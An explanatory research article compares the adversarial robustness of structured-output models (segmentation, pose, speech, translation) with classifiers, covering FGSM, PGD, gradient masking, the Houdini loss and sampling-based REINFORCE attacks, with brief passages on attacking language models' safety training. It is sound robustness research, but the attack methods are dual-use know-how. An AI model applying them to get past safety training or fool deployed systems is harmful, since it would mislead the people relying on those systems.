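# Are models with structured outputs harder to attack than classifiers?

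## Background: classifiers, structured outputs and adversarial attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output or one the attacker chose. Most research on adversarial examples concerns image classifiers, which take a picture and return a single label. Many other models return structured outputs, which have several linked parts. A segmentation model labels every pixel of an image, an object detector returns a set of boxes, and a speech recogniser or translator returns a text of no fixed length. Since about 2017, researchers have disagreed over whether such models are harder to attack than classifiers, partly because different papers use "structured" and "harder" to mean different things.

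### How an attack on a classifier works

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the standard illustration of an adversarial attack in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon. The pattern changed each pixel by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

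The pattern comes from the model's own loss function, which measures how wrong an output is. In training, developers use the gradient of the loss to adjust the model's weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient with respect to the input, which gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by the same amount in that direction:

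x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, L the loss and ε the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make to any one pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such small changes can fool a model. If a model multiplies n input values by weights of average size m and adds the results, FGSM can shift the total by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even when the change to each pixel is tiny. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a budget of 0.25 (on a scale from 0 to 1) gave a simple classifier an error rate of 99.9%.

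FGSM takes a single step. Its purpose is speed, and it does not look for the smallest perturbation that would work, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and brings the image back inside the budget after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε. If a pixel has changed by more than ε from its original value, the projection Π resets it to the nearest permitted value. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around the same image. The runs ended at different adversarial images with very similar losses, and they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence comes from classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small photographs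 in ten classes), so it does not show that the loss of a speech recogniser or a translator is as easy to increase.

Both formulas describe an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the output is wrong in any way. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives an output the attacker chose in advance. To run one, the attacker replaces y with the chosen label t and subtracts the gradient term instead of adding it, so that each step lowers the loss for t. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives both forms of FGSM.

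Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker lacks this access and has to query the model or work on a substitute. Substitutes are useful because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an example made on one model also fools another, even one with a different design and different training data. Transfer attacks usually do less damage than white-box attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on adversarial examples, and it kept 46% accuracy under their strongest white-box attacks but more than 64% under black-box and transfer attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends white-box testing because a model that withstands the better-informed attacker should also withstand the other.

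### Gradient masking

These methods work only if the gradient helps find adversarial examples. Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but the gradient doesn't lead to them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

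Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, replaces each pixel value with a row of on/off bits. The bits change in jumps, so they provide no usable gradient, and the attack that the defence's designers proposed left accuracy at 50% with a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues kept the bits when they ran the model forwards but replaced them with a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient, which reduced accuracy to zero at the same budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) still lists this problem, gradient masking, among the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and then fails.

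Structured models can have the same problem even without a deliberate defense. Most have a decoder, which turns the model's scores into the final output. A decoder may keep only the best-scoring word or discard overlapping boxes, and neither operation has a useful gradient. When an attack on such a model fails, the model may be robust, or the gradient may never have reached the input. Athalye and colleagues list some signs of the second case: one-step attacks do better than many-step ones, black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient search missed, or an attack falls short of 100% success even when the attacker may change the input without limit.

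### Three things called "structured"

Some papers use "structured output" to mean only that a model has many outputs. In *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, Long, Shelhamer and Darrell (2014) built a network that scores 21 classes at every pixel. Its loss is factorised, meaning that it is a sum of separate terms, one for each pixel, so its gradient is the sum of the pixels' gradients. An attacker can use such a loss directly in FGSM or PGD. Neighbouring pixels share most of the computation, but no term in the loss rewards them for agreeing with each other. Some earlier systems had added a random field to encourage this agreement, but Long and colleagues left it out.

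A random field belongs to the second sense, in which the model scores the whole output jointly. Sutton and McCallum (2010), in *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields*, describe a method for predicting many variables that depend on one another. Labelling the words of a sentence by part of speech is a typical use. "Sets" may be a noun or a verb, and the word next to it often settles the matter, so the model scores complete sequences of labels and picks the best. Speech recognisers that sum over possible alignments of sound and text also score the output as a whole. So do models that write one word at a time, which give a text of n words the probability

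p(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the training loss looks much like the one for segmentation. But here every term depends on the words before it, so if an attacker changes the first word, all the later predictions may shift.

The third sense concerns the task loss, the measure used to judge a system. Some task losses do not split into parts. Word error rate is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the output into the correct transcript, divided by the transcript's length. If the speaker said "the cat sat" and the recogniser returned "cat sat", the word error rate is one third because one of the three words is missing, although a position-by-position comparison would mark every word wrong. Segmentation researchers commonly use intersection over union. *A Survey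 on Deep Learning-based Architectures for Semantic Segmentation on 2D images* (2019) defines this, for a given class, as the number of pixels that the model and the correct labelling both assign to the class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. Missing one pixel lowers the score by 0.1 for a ten-pixel object and by 0.001 for a thousand-pixel object. Because the effect of a wrong pixel depends on the object's size, no sum over pixels can reproduce the measure. Developers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a differentiable loss used in place of the task loss.

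A model can have any one of these properties without the other two. The network of Long and colleagues has only the first if we judge it by the share of pixels it labels correctly. (They judged it by intersection over union, which adds the third.)

A model that tags photographs and scores whole sets of tags illustrates the second property alone. For one photograph, it gives a probability of 0.4 to no tags, 0.3 to "street" alone and 0.3 to "street" with "car". If we mark each tag separately, the best answer is "street" alone, because "street" has a total probability of 0.6 and "car" only 0.3. *On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers* (2020) explains that this measure, the Hamming loss, can be minimized one tag at a time even when the tags depend on each other. If we accept only a completely correct set, the best answer is no tags at all. The model is the same in both cases, but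 only the second measure needs the joint probabilities.

The third property also occurs in ordinary classifiers. Narasimhan, Kar and Jain (2015), in *Optimizing Non-decomposable Performance Measures*, study two-class problems such as spam filtering, where the error rate is misleading. If ten of a thousand emails are spam, a filter that lets everything through is right 99% of the time, but its Jaccard coefficient, which is intersection over union applied to emails instead of pixels, is zero. The Jaccard coefficient does not split into a sum over emails, even though the filter labels one email at a time.

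These distinctions matter when explaining why structured models might be harder to attack. If they resist attack because their task loss has no gradient, a spam filter judged by the Jaccard coefficient should share the advantage. If the reason is that the parts of the output depend on each other, a segmentation network with a purely per-pixel loss should gain little robustness.

### Four meanings of "harder to attack"

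"Harder to attack" usually means that attacks have a lower success rate at a fixed perturbation budget, ε. Carlini and colleagues generalize this to the worst loss that any permitted change can cause, averaged over the test inputs. They also define a second measure, the average size of the smallest perturbation that works.

The two measures can rank the same models differently. For example, model A might fail on half of its images after a change of size 1 and on the rest only after a change of size 20, while model B fails on every image at size 5. A is then easier to attack with a budget of 4, but B is easier with a budget of 8. The average smallest perturbation is 10.5 for A and 5 for B, so A looks more robust by that measure whatever the budget. In practice, nobody can compute either measure exactly for a large model. An attack gives only a lower bound on the possible damage, so a weak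 attack makes any model look robust.

A third meaning of "harder to attack" is that an attack takes more computation, but researchers disagree about whether this counts. Athalye and colleagues write that if an adversarial example takes ten seconds to find on one model and one second on another, robustness has not increased. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) includes computing effort in its description of an attacker because real attacks take resources. The computation required may deter a real attacker, but it is not evidence that adversarial examples are rare or far from the original input.

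Finally, the attacker may have set a more demanding goal. Athalye and colleagues call targeted attacks strictly harder than untargeted ones. They also consider them more meaningful on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, where an untargeted attack may succeed by getting a German shepherd labelled as a Doberman. The gap between the two goals is much larger with structured outputs. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ different ten-word sentences, and a fully targeted attack has to produce one particular sentence. An untargeted attack succeeds if it changes a single word or, on a segmentation network, the label of one pixel in 250,000. The same model can therefore look much harder or much easier to attack than a classifier, depending on what counts as success. *Center Smoothing* (2021), which presents a method for proving robustness, starts from this difficulty. For a classifier, the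 goal of robustness is an unchanged label, but there is no equally obvious goal for text, images or sets. Schwinn and colleagues add that, with large language models, even human raters may disagree about whether a response is harmful, and so about whether an attack on the model's safety training has worked.

A fair comparison therefore has to use the same type of input and the same attack goal, such as making the same share of the output wrong. Gradients are far less useful for attacking text than images because words are discrete, while pixel values are almost continuous. In February 2025, Schwinn and colleagues reported that automated attacks on even undefended language models typically fell well short of 100% success, whereas white-box attacks in earlier fields generally broke undefended models completely. They suspect that evaluations using current attacks overestimate robustness. A text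 classifier is a better baseline for a translator than an image classifier is, because it takes the same discrete input but returns one label.

Attack budgets are similarly hard to compare, because there is no way to convert a change of 0.031 per pixel into a change of three words. Even between two image models, the same ε may not give the attacker the same power. An image of 500 by 500 pixels has about five times as many values as one of 224 by 224, and the attacker's total effect grows with the number of values, according to the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues.

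Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) claim in *Seq2Sick* that models that turn one text into another are "intrinsically more robust" than image classifiers, because their input is discrete and their possible outputs are almost unlimited. This comparison changes both the type of input and the type of output. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017) had earlier argued in *Houdini* that models with structured outputs were difficult to attack because existing attacks suited classification and followed the gradient of the wrong loss.

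## Whether a structured loss denies the attacker a useful gradient

Cisse and colleagues begin their argument with the attacker's goal, which is a high word error rate for a speech recogniser or a low intersection over union for a segmentation model. FGSM and PGD need a loss with a useful gradient, and neither measure has one.

When an attacker adds a little noise to a recording, the speech recogniser's scores shift slightly, but the same transcript usually still scores best, so the word error rate does not change. With enough noise, a different transcript scores best and the word error rate jumps. The gradient of the word error rate is zero between jumps. Pose estimation, which locates a person's joints in a photograph, has the same difficulty. Researchers judge it by the share of correct keypoints, which are those predicted within a set distance of their true positions.

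A factorised training loss has no such problem, because its gradient is the sum of the gradients for the separate outputs. But raising this surrogate may not raise the task loss. Cisse and colleagues consider that relationship well established for classification, but for structured models they knew of no guarantee for the usual surrogates, including the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss used to train speech recognisers. They expected a positive correlation at best. Direct loss minimisation estimates the gradient of the task loss itself, but it needs a computationally heavy extra search over possible outputs at every step and is sensitive to its settings. Cisse and colleagues conclude that attacking a structured model takes more expertise and offers less assurance of success. A review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), repeats the point that an attacker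 should ideally maximise the evaluation measure and not the training loss.

This claim concerns the attacker's tools, and a better loss would remove the obstacle. It does not imply that adversarial examples are rarer or further from the original inputs for structured models.

### The Houdini loss

Cisse and colleagues proposed such a loss and named it Houdini. Let g(x, y) be the score that the model gives to the complete output y, let ŷ be the output with the highest score, and let ℓ(ŷ, y) be the task loss. Then

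ℓ_H = P( g(x, y) − g(x, ŷ) < γ ) · ℓ(ŷ, y)

where γ is random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Write δ for the score gap g(x, y) − g(x, ŷ). Because ŷ has the highest score, δ is zero or negative, and the probability lies between 0.5 and 1. Houdini therefore never exceeds the task loss, and it approaches the task loss as the model becomes more confident in the wrong output.

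The probability is a smooth function of the scores, and its derivative with respect to δ is −(1/√2π) · e^(−δ²/2). The task loss is just a number computed from two outputs, so the attacker treats it as a constant. The chain rule then gives

∇ₓℓ_H = (1/√2π) · e^(−δ²/2) · ℓ(ŷ, y) · [ ∇ₓg(x, ŷ) − ∇ₓg(x, y) ]

An attacker who follows this gradient raises the score of the wrong output and lowers the score of the correct one.

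If a transcript has two of its five words wrong, the task loss is 0.4. With a score gap of −0.5, the probability is 0.69 and the Houdini loss is 0.28. The factor in front of the square bracket is 0.399 × 0.882 × 0.4, or about 0.14. With a gap of −4, the probability is 0.99997 and Houdini almost equals the task loss, but the factor falls to about 0.00005, which is about 2,600 times smaller. The design therefore involves a trade-off, because the more closely Houdini matches the task loss, the more its gradient resembles the task loss's gradient, which is zero.

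The gradient is also zero when an untargeted attack starts from a correct output, because ŷ then equals y and the task loss is zero. The attacker has to substitute another output for ŷ, such as the one with the second-highest score. The gap is then positive, and a gap of +4 shrinks the gradient as much as one of −4, so Houdini's gradient is small when the model is confidently correct.

With a single pair of outputs, everything in front of the square bracket is one positive number, which has no effect on FGSM because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient. The task loss can change the direction of the step only if the attacker sums many Houdini terms, for instance one for each joint, because it then gives some terms more weight than others.

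*Efficient Structured Surrogate Loss and Regularization in Structured Prediction* (Choi, 2018) defined a training loss of nearly the same form, ProbLoss, which also multiplies a task loss (the number of wrong parts) by a Gaussian probability. But Choi assumes separate noise for each part, so the variance is 2H/π if H parts are wrong. This matters for long outputs, whose score gaps tend to be larger. With 25 wrong parts, the noise has a standard deviation of about 4, and a gap of −4 leaves the gradient at 60% of its maximum, compared with 0.03% under Houdini's fixed noise.

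### Results on pose, segmentation and speech

In 2017, Cisse and colleagues tested Houdini on three kinds of model, each time comparing it with the same attack using the model's own training loss.

The pose estimator was an Hourglass network, which produces a map of scores for each joint and takes the highest point as the joint's position. Its training loss is the mean squared error (MSE) of these maps. The test set was 3,000 images from the MPII collection, and a predicted joint counted as correct if it lay within half a head's length of the true position. For ŷ, Cisse and colleagues used the best-scoring position outside that distance. After 100 steps, Houdini reduced the share of correct joints from 89.4% to 0.57%, while MSE reduced it to 24.12%. Even 300 steps with MSE did not bring it close to zero. Many of the wrong poses still looked plausible, with left and right limbs swapped or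 joints taken from several people.

For segmentation, they attacked Dilation10, a network trained with a per-pixel loss, on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. They also ran targeted attacks on both models, aimed at making each model return the pose or label map of a different image. In one demonstration, the segmentation network labelled a street scene with the outline of a cartoon minion.

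The table gives the average perturbation size (the root mean square change per pixel) that each loss needed, so lower numbers mean a better attack. "Halfway" means 50% correct keypoints for pose and a 50% drop in intersection over union for segmentation. "End" means the attack had converged or run for 300 steps.

| Attack | Point of comparison | Training loss | Houdini | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
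| Pose, untargeted | Halfway | 0.0048 | 0.0037 | 23% |
| Pose, untargeted | End | 0.0093 | 0.0048 | 48% |
| Pose, targeted | Halfway | 0.0050 | 0.0049 | 2% |
| Pose, targeted | End | 0.0089 | 0.0079 | 11% |
| Segmentation, untargeted | Halfway | 0.0037 | 0.0026 | 30% |
| Segmentation, untargeted | End | 0.0117 | 0.0095 | 19% |
| Segmentation, targeted | Halfway | 0.0074 | 0.0054 | 27% |
| Segmentation, targeted | End | 0.0389 | 0.0392 | none |

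Houdini is clearly better in all four untargeted rows. Among the targeted rows, only segmentation at the halfway point shows a comparable gain. The halfway rows give a fairer comparison, because two attacks may have done different amounts of damage when they end.

The speech recogniser resembled DeepSpeech 2 and had a word error rate of 12% on 2,620 clean recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of read English. With a budget of 0.05, an attack on the CTC loss raised the rate to 20% and Houdini raised it to 46.5%. At 0.1 the figures were 29.8% and 66.5%, and at 0.3 they were 68% and 96.1%. The character error rate was much lower, at 12% under Houdini's strongest attack, so many of the wrong words probably differed from the right ones by only a letter or two.

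Cisse and colleagues tested whether about 100 listeners could distinguish 100 adversarial recordings from the originals. Each listener heard an original and its adversarial version in random order, then heard one of the two again and said which it was. At least nine people judged each recording. Listeners were right in 53.73% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Cisse and colleagues don't give the budget for this test, but they report the same figure in a comparison at a budget of 0.05, so the result may not hold for the louder perturbations that pushed the error rate above 90%.

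That comparison was with the structured probit loss, an older surrogate that averages the task loss over random changes to the model's weights. The probit loss tracks the task loss, but computing a stable gradient can require hundreds or thousands of decoder runs per step. With 20 runs, it gave a higher character error rate than Houdini (5.97% against 4.50%), but listeners recognised every one of its recordings as altered, apparently because the random changes added audible white noise.

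Cisse and colleagues' targeted attacks on speech mostly failed. When the target was "a green thank saint frenzier", the recogniser returned "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". When the target sounded less like the original, the transcript was wrong but not close to the target. They took this as a sign that speech recognisers are much harder to target than vision models. A year later, Carlini and Wagner produced freely chosen transcripts by following the gradient of the CTC loss, which Houdini was meant to improve on.

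The speech experiment is also weak evidence that the word error rate itself helped. Cisse and colleagues used the phrase "Forty Two" as ŷ for every recording. Its word error rate against the correct transcript stays the same throughout the attack, so it only multiplies the gradient by a constant. If they took the sign steps their formula prescribes for this kind of budget, the constant had no effect. Houdini's advantage would then come from raising the score of a particular wrong transcript while lowering that of the right one, which any loss based on a difference of scores can do.

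None of the three experiments included a classifier, so they can't show that structured models are harder to attack. They do show that the gradient of the ordinary training loss was useful to an attacker. Attacks using it removed almost three quarters of the correct keypoints within 100 steps and halved intersection over union with an average change of 0.0037. That change is less than one step of an 8-bit image if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

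### Whether surrogates track the task loss better in classification

Classification error has no useful gradient either, because a small change to an image usually leaves the predicted label unchanged until, at some point, it flips. Attackers of classifiers have always used a surrogate loss instead, normally cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability. Any advantage for structured models therefore has to come from how closely the surrogate matches the attacker's goal.

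Cisse and colleagues based their contrast on consistency. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) explains that a surrogate loss is Bayes-consistent if, in the limit, bringing its average down to the lowest possible value also brings the average task loss down to its lowest possible value. Cross-entropy has this property for classification, as *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023) notes.

Later theory supports what they wrote about the common structured surrogates. *Structured Prediction with Stronger Consistency Guarantees* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) proves that the losses behind several well-known methods, including structured support vector machines and a form of conditional random field, are not Bayes-consistent. It also cites earlier results that plain cross-entropy over whole outputs cannot be consistent for every task loss, because the task loss doesn't appear in it. The photograph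 tagger described earlier is an example, since the best answer for the same probabilities depends on the task loss.

Segmentation researchers have a surrogate loss designed for intersection over union, the Lovász hinge. *Structured Prediction with Abstention via the Lovász Hinge* (Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Nueve, 2025) proved that the hinge is inconsistent unless the measure is a weighted sum over the outputs, which intersection over union is not. The hinge is instead consistent for a different task, in which the model may decline to label some pixels.

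Consistent surrogates for structured outputs do exist. *On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses* (2017) notes that the probit and ramp losses are consistent, though hard to minimise with any guarantee, and analyses a quadratic surrogate that avoids this difficulty. Mao and colleagues add a family that includes a structured version of cross-entropy. Under suitable conditions, a model whose average surrogate loss is within ε of the optimum has an average task loss within 2√ε of its own optimum. This bound is loose, since at ε = 0.01 it allows the average task loss to be up to 0.2 above its optimum. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) gives a bound proportional to ε instead.

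These theorems all concern learning, in which the developer adjusts the model to minimise the average loss over a distribution of data. An attacker wants to increase the loss of a fixed model on a single input. A surrogate can therefore be consistent for training and still mislead an attacker who uses it.

Cross-entropy in a ten-class classifier is an example. If the loss is below ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the correct label has a probability above one half, so the classifier must be right. If the loss is above ln 10 ≈ 2.30, the correct label has a probability below one tenth, so some other label beats it. Between these values the classifier may be right or wrong, and an attacker can raise the loss from 0.7 to 2 without changing the predicted label.

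*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) calls an attacker's loss "consistent" if a higher loss always means a stronger attack. The paper breaks thirteen published defences, most for image classifiers, and lists an inconsistent loss among the lessons from five of them. With such a loss, an attacker could reach the highest possible value and still fail to fool the model. Poor surrogate losses are therefore an old problem for attacks on classifiers too.

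Cross-entropy can also lose its gradient altogether, because the computer rounds the gradient to zero when a classifier gives the correct label a probability very close to 1. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) reports a CIFAR-10 model on which this happened for almost every pixel value, so PGD had little effect. Dividing the model's scores by a constant before computing the loss does not change which label scores highest, but it made the attack much more effective.

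### The logit-margin loss

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* compared seven losses for targeted attacks on classifiers and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. In the average case on MNIST, and with one way of keeping pixel values valid, three losses computed from the final probabilities succeeded only 44% to 55% of the time. Cross-entropy always succeeded but needed an average distortion of 4.35. The loss that the paper adopted also always succeeded and needed only 3.47. It uses the logits Z, the raw scores from which the classifier calculates its probabilities:

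f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The attacker minimises f. While a label other than the target t has the highest logit, f is positive and each gradient step raises the target's logit relative to the highest other logit. Once the target leads by κ, f stays at −κ and its gradient is zero. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) recommends logits because they change roughly in proportion to the input, while cross-entropy may change exponentially. In its tests on two small CIFAR-10 models, the logit version succeeded on every image, while versions based on probabilities or cross-entropy failed on images where the cross-entropy was zero.

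In an untargeted attack, the attacker lowers the score of the correct label y relative to the other labels by minimising max(Z_y − max_{i≠y} Zᵢ, −κ). A classifier has one such term, so the attack is over once the term reaches −κ and its gradient becomes zero. The cut-off at −κ matters more for a segmentation model, which has one term per pixel.

An attacker who maximises average cross-entropy can end up choosing a perturbation that makes fewer pixels wrong. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels and two classes, and the cross-entropy is 0.1 at every pixel, so all the labels are right. A perturbation that raises the loss to 50 at only ten pixels makes those ten wrong and brings the average loss to 0.599. One that raises the loss to 1 at 500 pixels makes all 500 wrong, because the correct label's probability there falls to 0.37, but it brings the average to only 0.55. With the logit-margin loss,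 a pixel stops contributing to the gradient once a wrong label leads by κ, so the attack is directed at the pixels that are still right.

Ordinary classifiers do not have this difficulty, because it comes from adding up many terms that have no upper limit. But it has little to do with whether the task loss splits into parts, since it also arises when the attacker only wants to maximise the number of wrong pixels, which is a plain sum. The attacker can still find a gradient easily but has trouble dividing the perturbation budget among the outputs, so later segmentation attacks change the weights of the pixels.

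Houdini's gradient also fades as the wrong output's lead grows, so in a sum over joints, those that are already wrong count for less. Unlike Houdini, the logit-margin loss keeps its full gradient on outputs that the model gets right very confidently. Cisse and colleagues compared Houdini with the training losses and the probit loss, but not with a logit margin for each joint or pixel. Their results therefore can't show how much of the gain came from the task loss and how much would come from any loss that gives less weight to outputs that are already wrong. In pose estimation, this weighting seems likely to account for much of the gain. An attacker can raise the MSE by changing a score map anywhere, even if its highest point never moves, whereas Houdini directly compares the score at the true position with the highest score outside the permitted distance.

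The exact measure also matters less as the attack gets stronger. If every pixel has the wrong label, the share of correct pixels and the intersection over union for every class are both zero. In 2023, *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* still used each detector's or segmenter's own training loss to guide its attacks, because the losses of such models vary so much.

### When the attacker names the exact output

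The argument that a structured loss denies the attacker a useful gradient is weakest for fully targeted attacks, where the attacker has chosen one output t and can minimise its negative log-probability, −log p(t | x′). For a segmentation network, this loss is a sum over pixels. For a model that generates one word at a time, it is a sum over words, by the chain rule of probability. For a CTC recogniser, an efficient algorithm computes it by summing the probabilities of all the alignments that produce the chosen text. All three losses have exact gradients, even though the last two models score the output jointly.

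A low enough value of this surrogate also guarantees that the target is the most probable output. If −log p(t | x′) falls below ln 2, the target has more than half of the total probability. The same guarantee holds for a classifier at the same threshold. For a model that writes word by word, it also covers a simple decoder that picks the most likely word at each step, because a product of probabilities can exceed one half only if each of them does, which makes every target word the most likely at its step. The guarantee does not cover every decoder, and a target with thousands of parts may be hard to reach for other reasons. But the attacker has a useful gradient, which may be why Houdini gained so little in several of the targeted tests.

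In an untargeted attack on a whole sentence, by contrast, the attacker can lower the probability of the correct transcript until the model outputs another one, but the new transcript may differ by only a single letter. The probability of the correct transcript carries no information about how wrong its replacement will be.

### Goals that many outputs would satisfy

What still lacks an exact gradient is a goal that a great many outputs would satisfy equally well, such as any transcript with at least half its words wrong or any translation with a low quality score. Attackers can estimate a gradient for these goals by sampling. Let r(y) be the task loss of output y. If the model draws its output at random from p(y | x), the expected task loss has the gradient

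∇ₓ Σ p(y | x) · r(y) = Σ p(y | x) · r(y) · ∇ₓ log p(y | x)

because p · ∇log p equals ∇p. The right-hand side is an average over the model's own outputs, and r needs no gradient. The attacker samples some outputs, computes the task loss of each, and uses the results to weight the gradients of their log-probabilities.

To reduce the noise in this estimate, attackers usually subtract from each task loss the average of the others. If four sampled transcripts have word error rates of 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.6, their weights are −0.27, −0.27, 0 and 0.53, so the next step makes the worst transcript more likely and the two perfect ones less likely. If all four samples are perfect, every weight is zero and so is the estimated gradient. This can happen for many steps in a row when the model is confident.

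An attacker can add up the expected task loss exactly for a classifier with ten labels, but has to estimate it by sampling for a structured model with 10⁴⁰ possible sentences, which takes more computation and gives a noisy result. The expected task loss is also a surrogate, because it averages over randomly drawn outputs, while many systems return only the best-scoring one.

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of sampling to language models in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*. They argue that the likelihood of one fixed response is an inconsistent objective when many responses would serve the attacker. In *RL-ATTACK* (2026), the attacker samples word replacements from a separate network, scores the results, and uses the same formula to get a gradient for that network's weights. This attack needs no gradient from the attacked model, so it does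 not matter whether that model outputs a label or a paragraph.

An attacker can also use a learned approximation of the loss. *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks* (2023) trains extra layers to predict a translation's BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences it shares with a reference translation. Unlike BLEU, the prediction has a gradient. The attack then changes the translator's internal representation of the sentence and passes the result to the decoder, but there may be no actual sentence that would produce that representation.

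Gradient attacks can do considerable damage to translations, as measured by BLEU score. The attack in *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models* (2023) counted as successful only if it cut a translation's BLEU score by more than half. It succeeded on over 60% of sentences in every setting tested, while average similarity in meaning between the original and altered sentences stayed above 0.85 on a scale where 1 means identical.

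## Many outputs, one input: theory and guarantees

An attacker with a good gradient still faces a second difficulty, because all the outputs of a structured model depend on the same input. Someone attacking a classifier on a hundred photographs can alter each one separately and use the full perturbation budget every time, but fooling a segmentation network at a hundred pixels of one photograph has to be done with one altered image, within one budget. How much this matters depends on how many outputs have to be wrong, and on whether a change that makes one output wrong also makes the others wrong.

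### A linear example

Suppose a model has M outputs, all correct and all with the same margin m, the amount by which the correct label's score exceeds the next best. Suppose also that the scores are linear, so a change δ to the input changes the margin of output i by gᵢ · δ, where gᵢ is the margin's gradient. Every gradient has length 1, and the attacker's budget limits the L2 norm of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. To flip output i, the attacker moves the input a distance m in the direction −gᵢ.

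If the gradients are orthogonal (at right angles to each other), a step against one leaves the other margins unchanged. To flip every output, the attacker has to add up M steps, δ = −m(g₁ + … + g_M), which has length m√M by Pythagoras's theorem. If the gradients are identical, the step that flips one output flips them all. If two gradients are opposed, any step that lowers one margin raises the other, so no budget is large enough to flip both.

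With 100 outputs, the smallest perturbations that work are:

| Gradients | One output wrong | 25 wrong | All 100 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | m | m | m |
| Orthogonal | m | 5m | 10m |
| 50 opposed to the other 50 | m | m | impossible |

A classifier with the same margin and gradient length also takes a perturbation of size m to fool, so a structured model has no advantage if the attacker needs only one wrong output. It may even be easier to attack, because real margins differ and the attacker can choose the output with the smallest one. If 99 pixels have a margin of 5 and one pixel on the edge of an object has a margin of 0.1, a perturbation of size 0.1 is enough. Adding outputs can reduce the perturbation needed to make at least one of them wrong, but never increase it. Making all of them wrong takes a perturbation at least as large as the largest margin, and adding outputs never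 reduces the size needed.

The square root of M factor also depends on the norm. An L∞ budget, the kind used in FGSM and PGD, limits the change to each pixel separately. If each output depends on its own set of pixels, the gradients are orthogonal, but the attacker can change all the pixels by the full ε at once, so flipping all the outputs takes no larger an ε than flipping one.

### The theorem of Mao and colleagues

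Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) turned the idea of conflicting gradients into a theorem in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*. (This is a different group from the Mao and colleagues who proved the consistency results for surrogate losses.) They treat each output as a task, so a segmentation network has one task per pixel. They define a model's vulnerability as the largest change in loss that a permitted perturbation can cause, averaged over the data.

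For a very small budget ε, the loss is almost linear, and the largest change is ε times the length of the loss gradient. Let uᵢ be the gradient of output i's loss with respect to the input. The model's loss is the average over the outputs, so its gradient is the average of the uᵢ, with squared length

‖(1/M) Σ uᵢ‖² = (1/M²) · ( Σ ‖uᵢ‖² + 2 Σ_{i<j} uᵢ · uⱼ )

Suppose every uᵢ has mean zero and the same mean squared length s², and the gradients of different outputs are uncorrelated. Averaged over the data, the products uᵢ · uⱼ are then zero, the first sum is Ms², and the whole expression is s²/M. Taking the square root and multiplying by ε gives a vulnerability of about εs/√M. This uses the root mean square length, which is an upper bound on the average length. With 100 uncorrelated outputs, the average loss is a tenth as sensitive as the loss of a single output.

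Outputs of a real model are correlated. If every pair has correlation ρ, so that uᵢ · uⱼ averages ρs², the factor 1/√M becomes

√( (1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M )

With M = 100, the factor is 0.10 for ρ = 0, 0.51 for ρ = 0.25 and 1 for ρ = 1. As M grows, it falls toward √ρ. With ρ = 0.25, going from 100 outputs to 250,000 lowers the factor only from 0.51 to 0.50, while for uncorrelated outputs it would fall to 0.002. Once there are more than a few dozen outputs, their correlation therefore matters much more than their number.

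Mao and colleagues found a similar pattern in a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. They attacked only random subsets of its output pixels and averaged the results over 20 choices of subset. As the subsets grew, the gradient's norm shrank and accuracy under FGSM and PGD improved. The improvement was fastest for small subsets, whose pixels tend to lie far apart. In larger subsets, correlation between neighbouring pixels slowed the gains.

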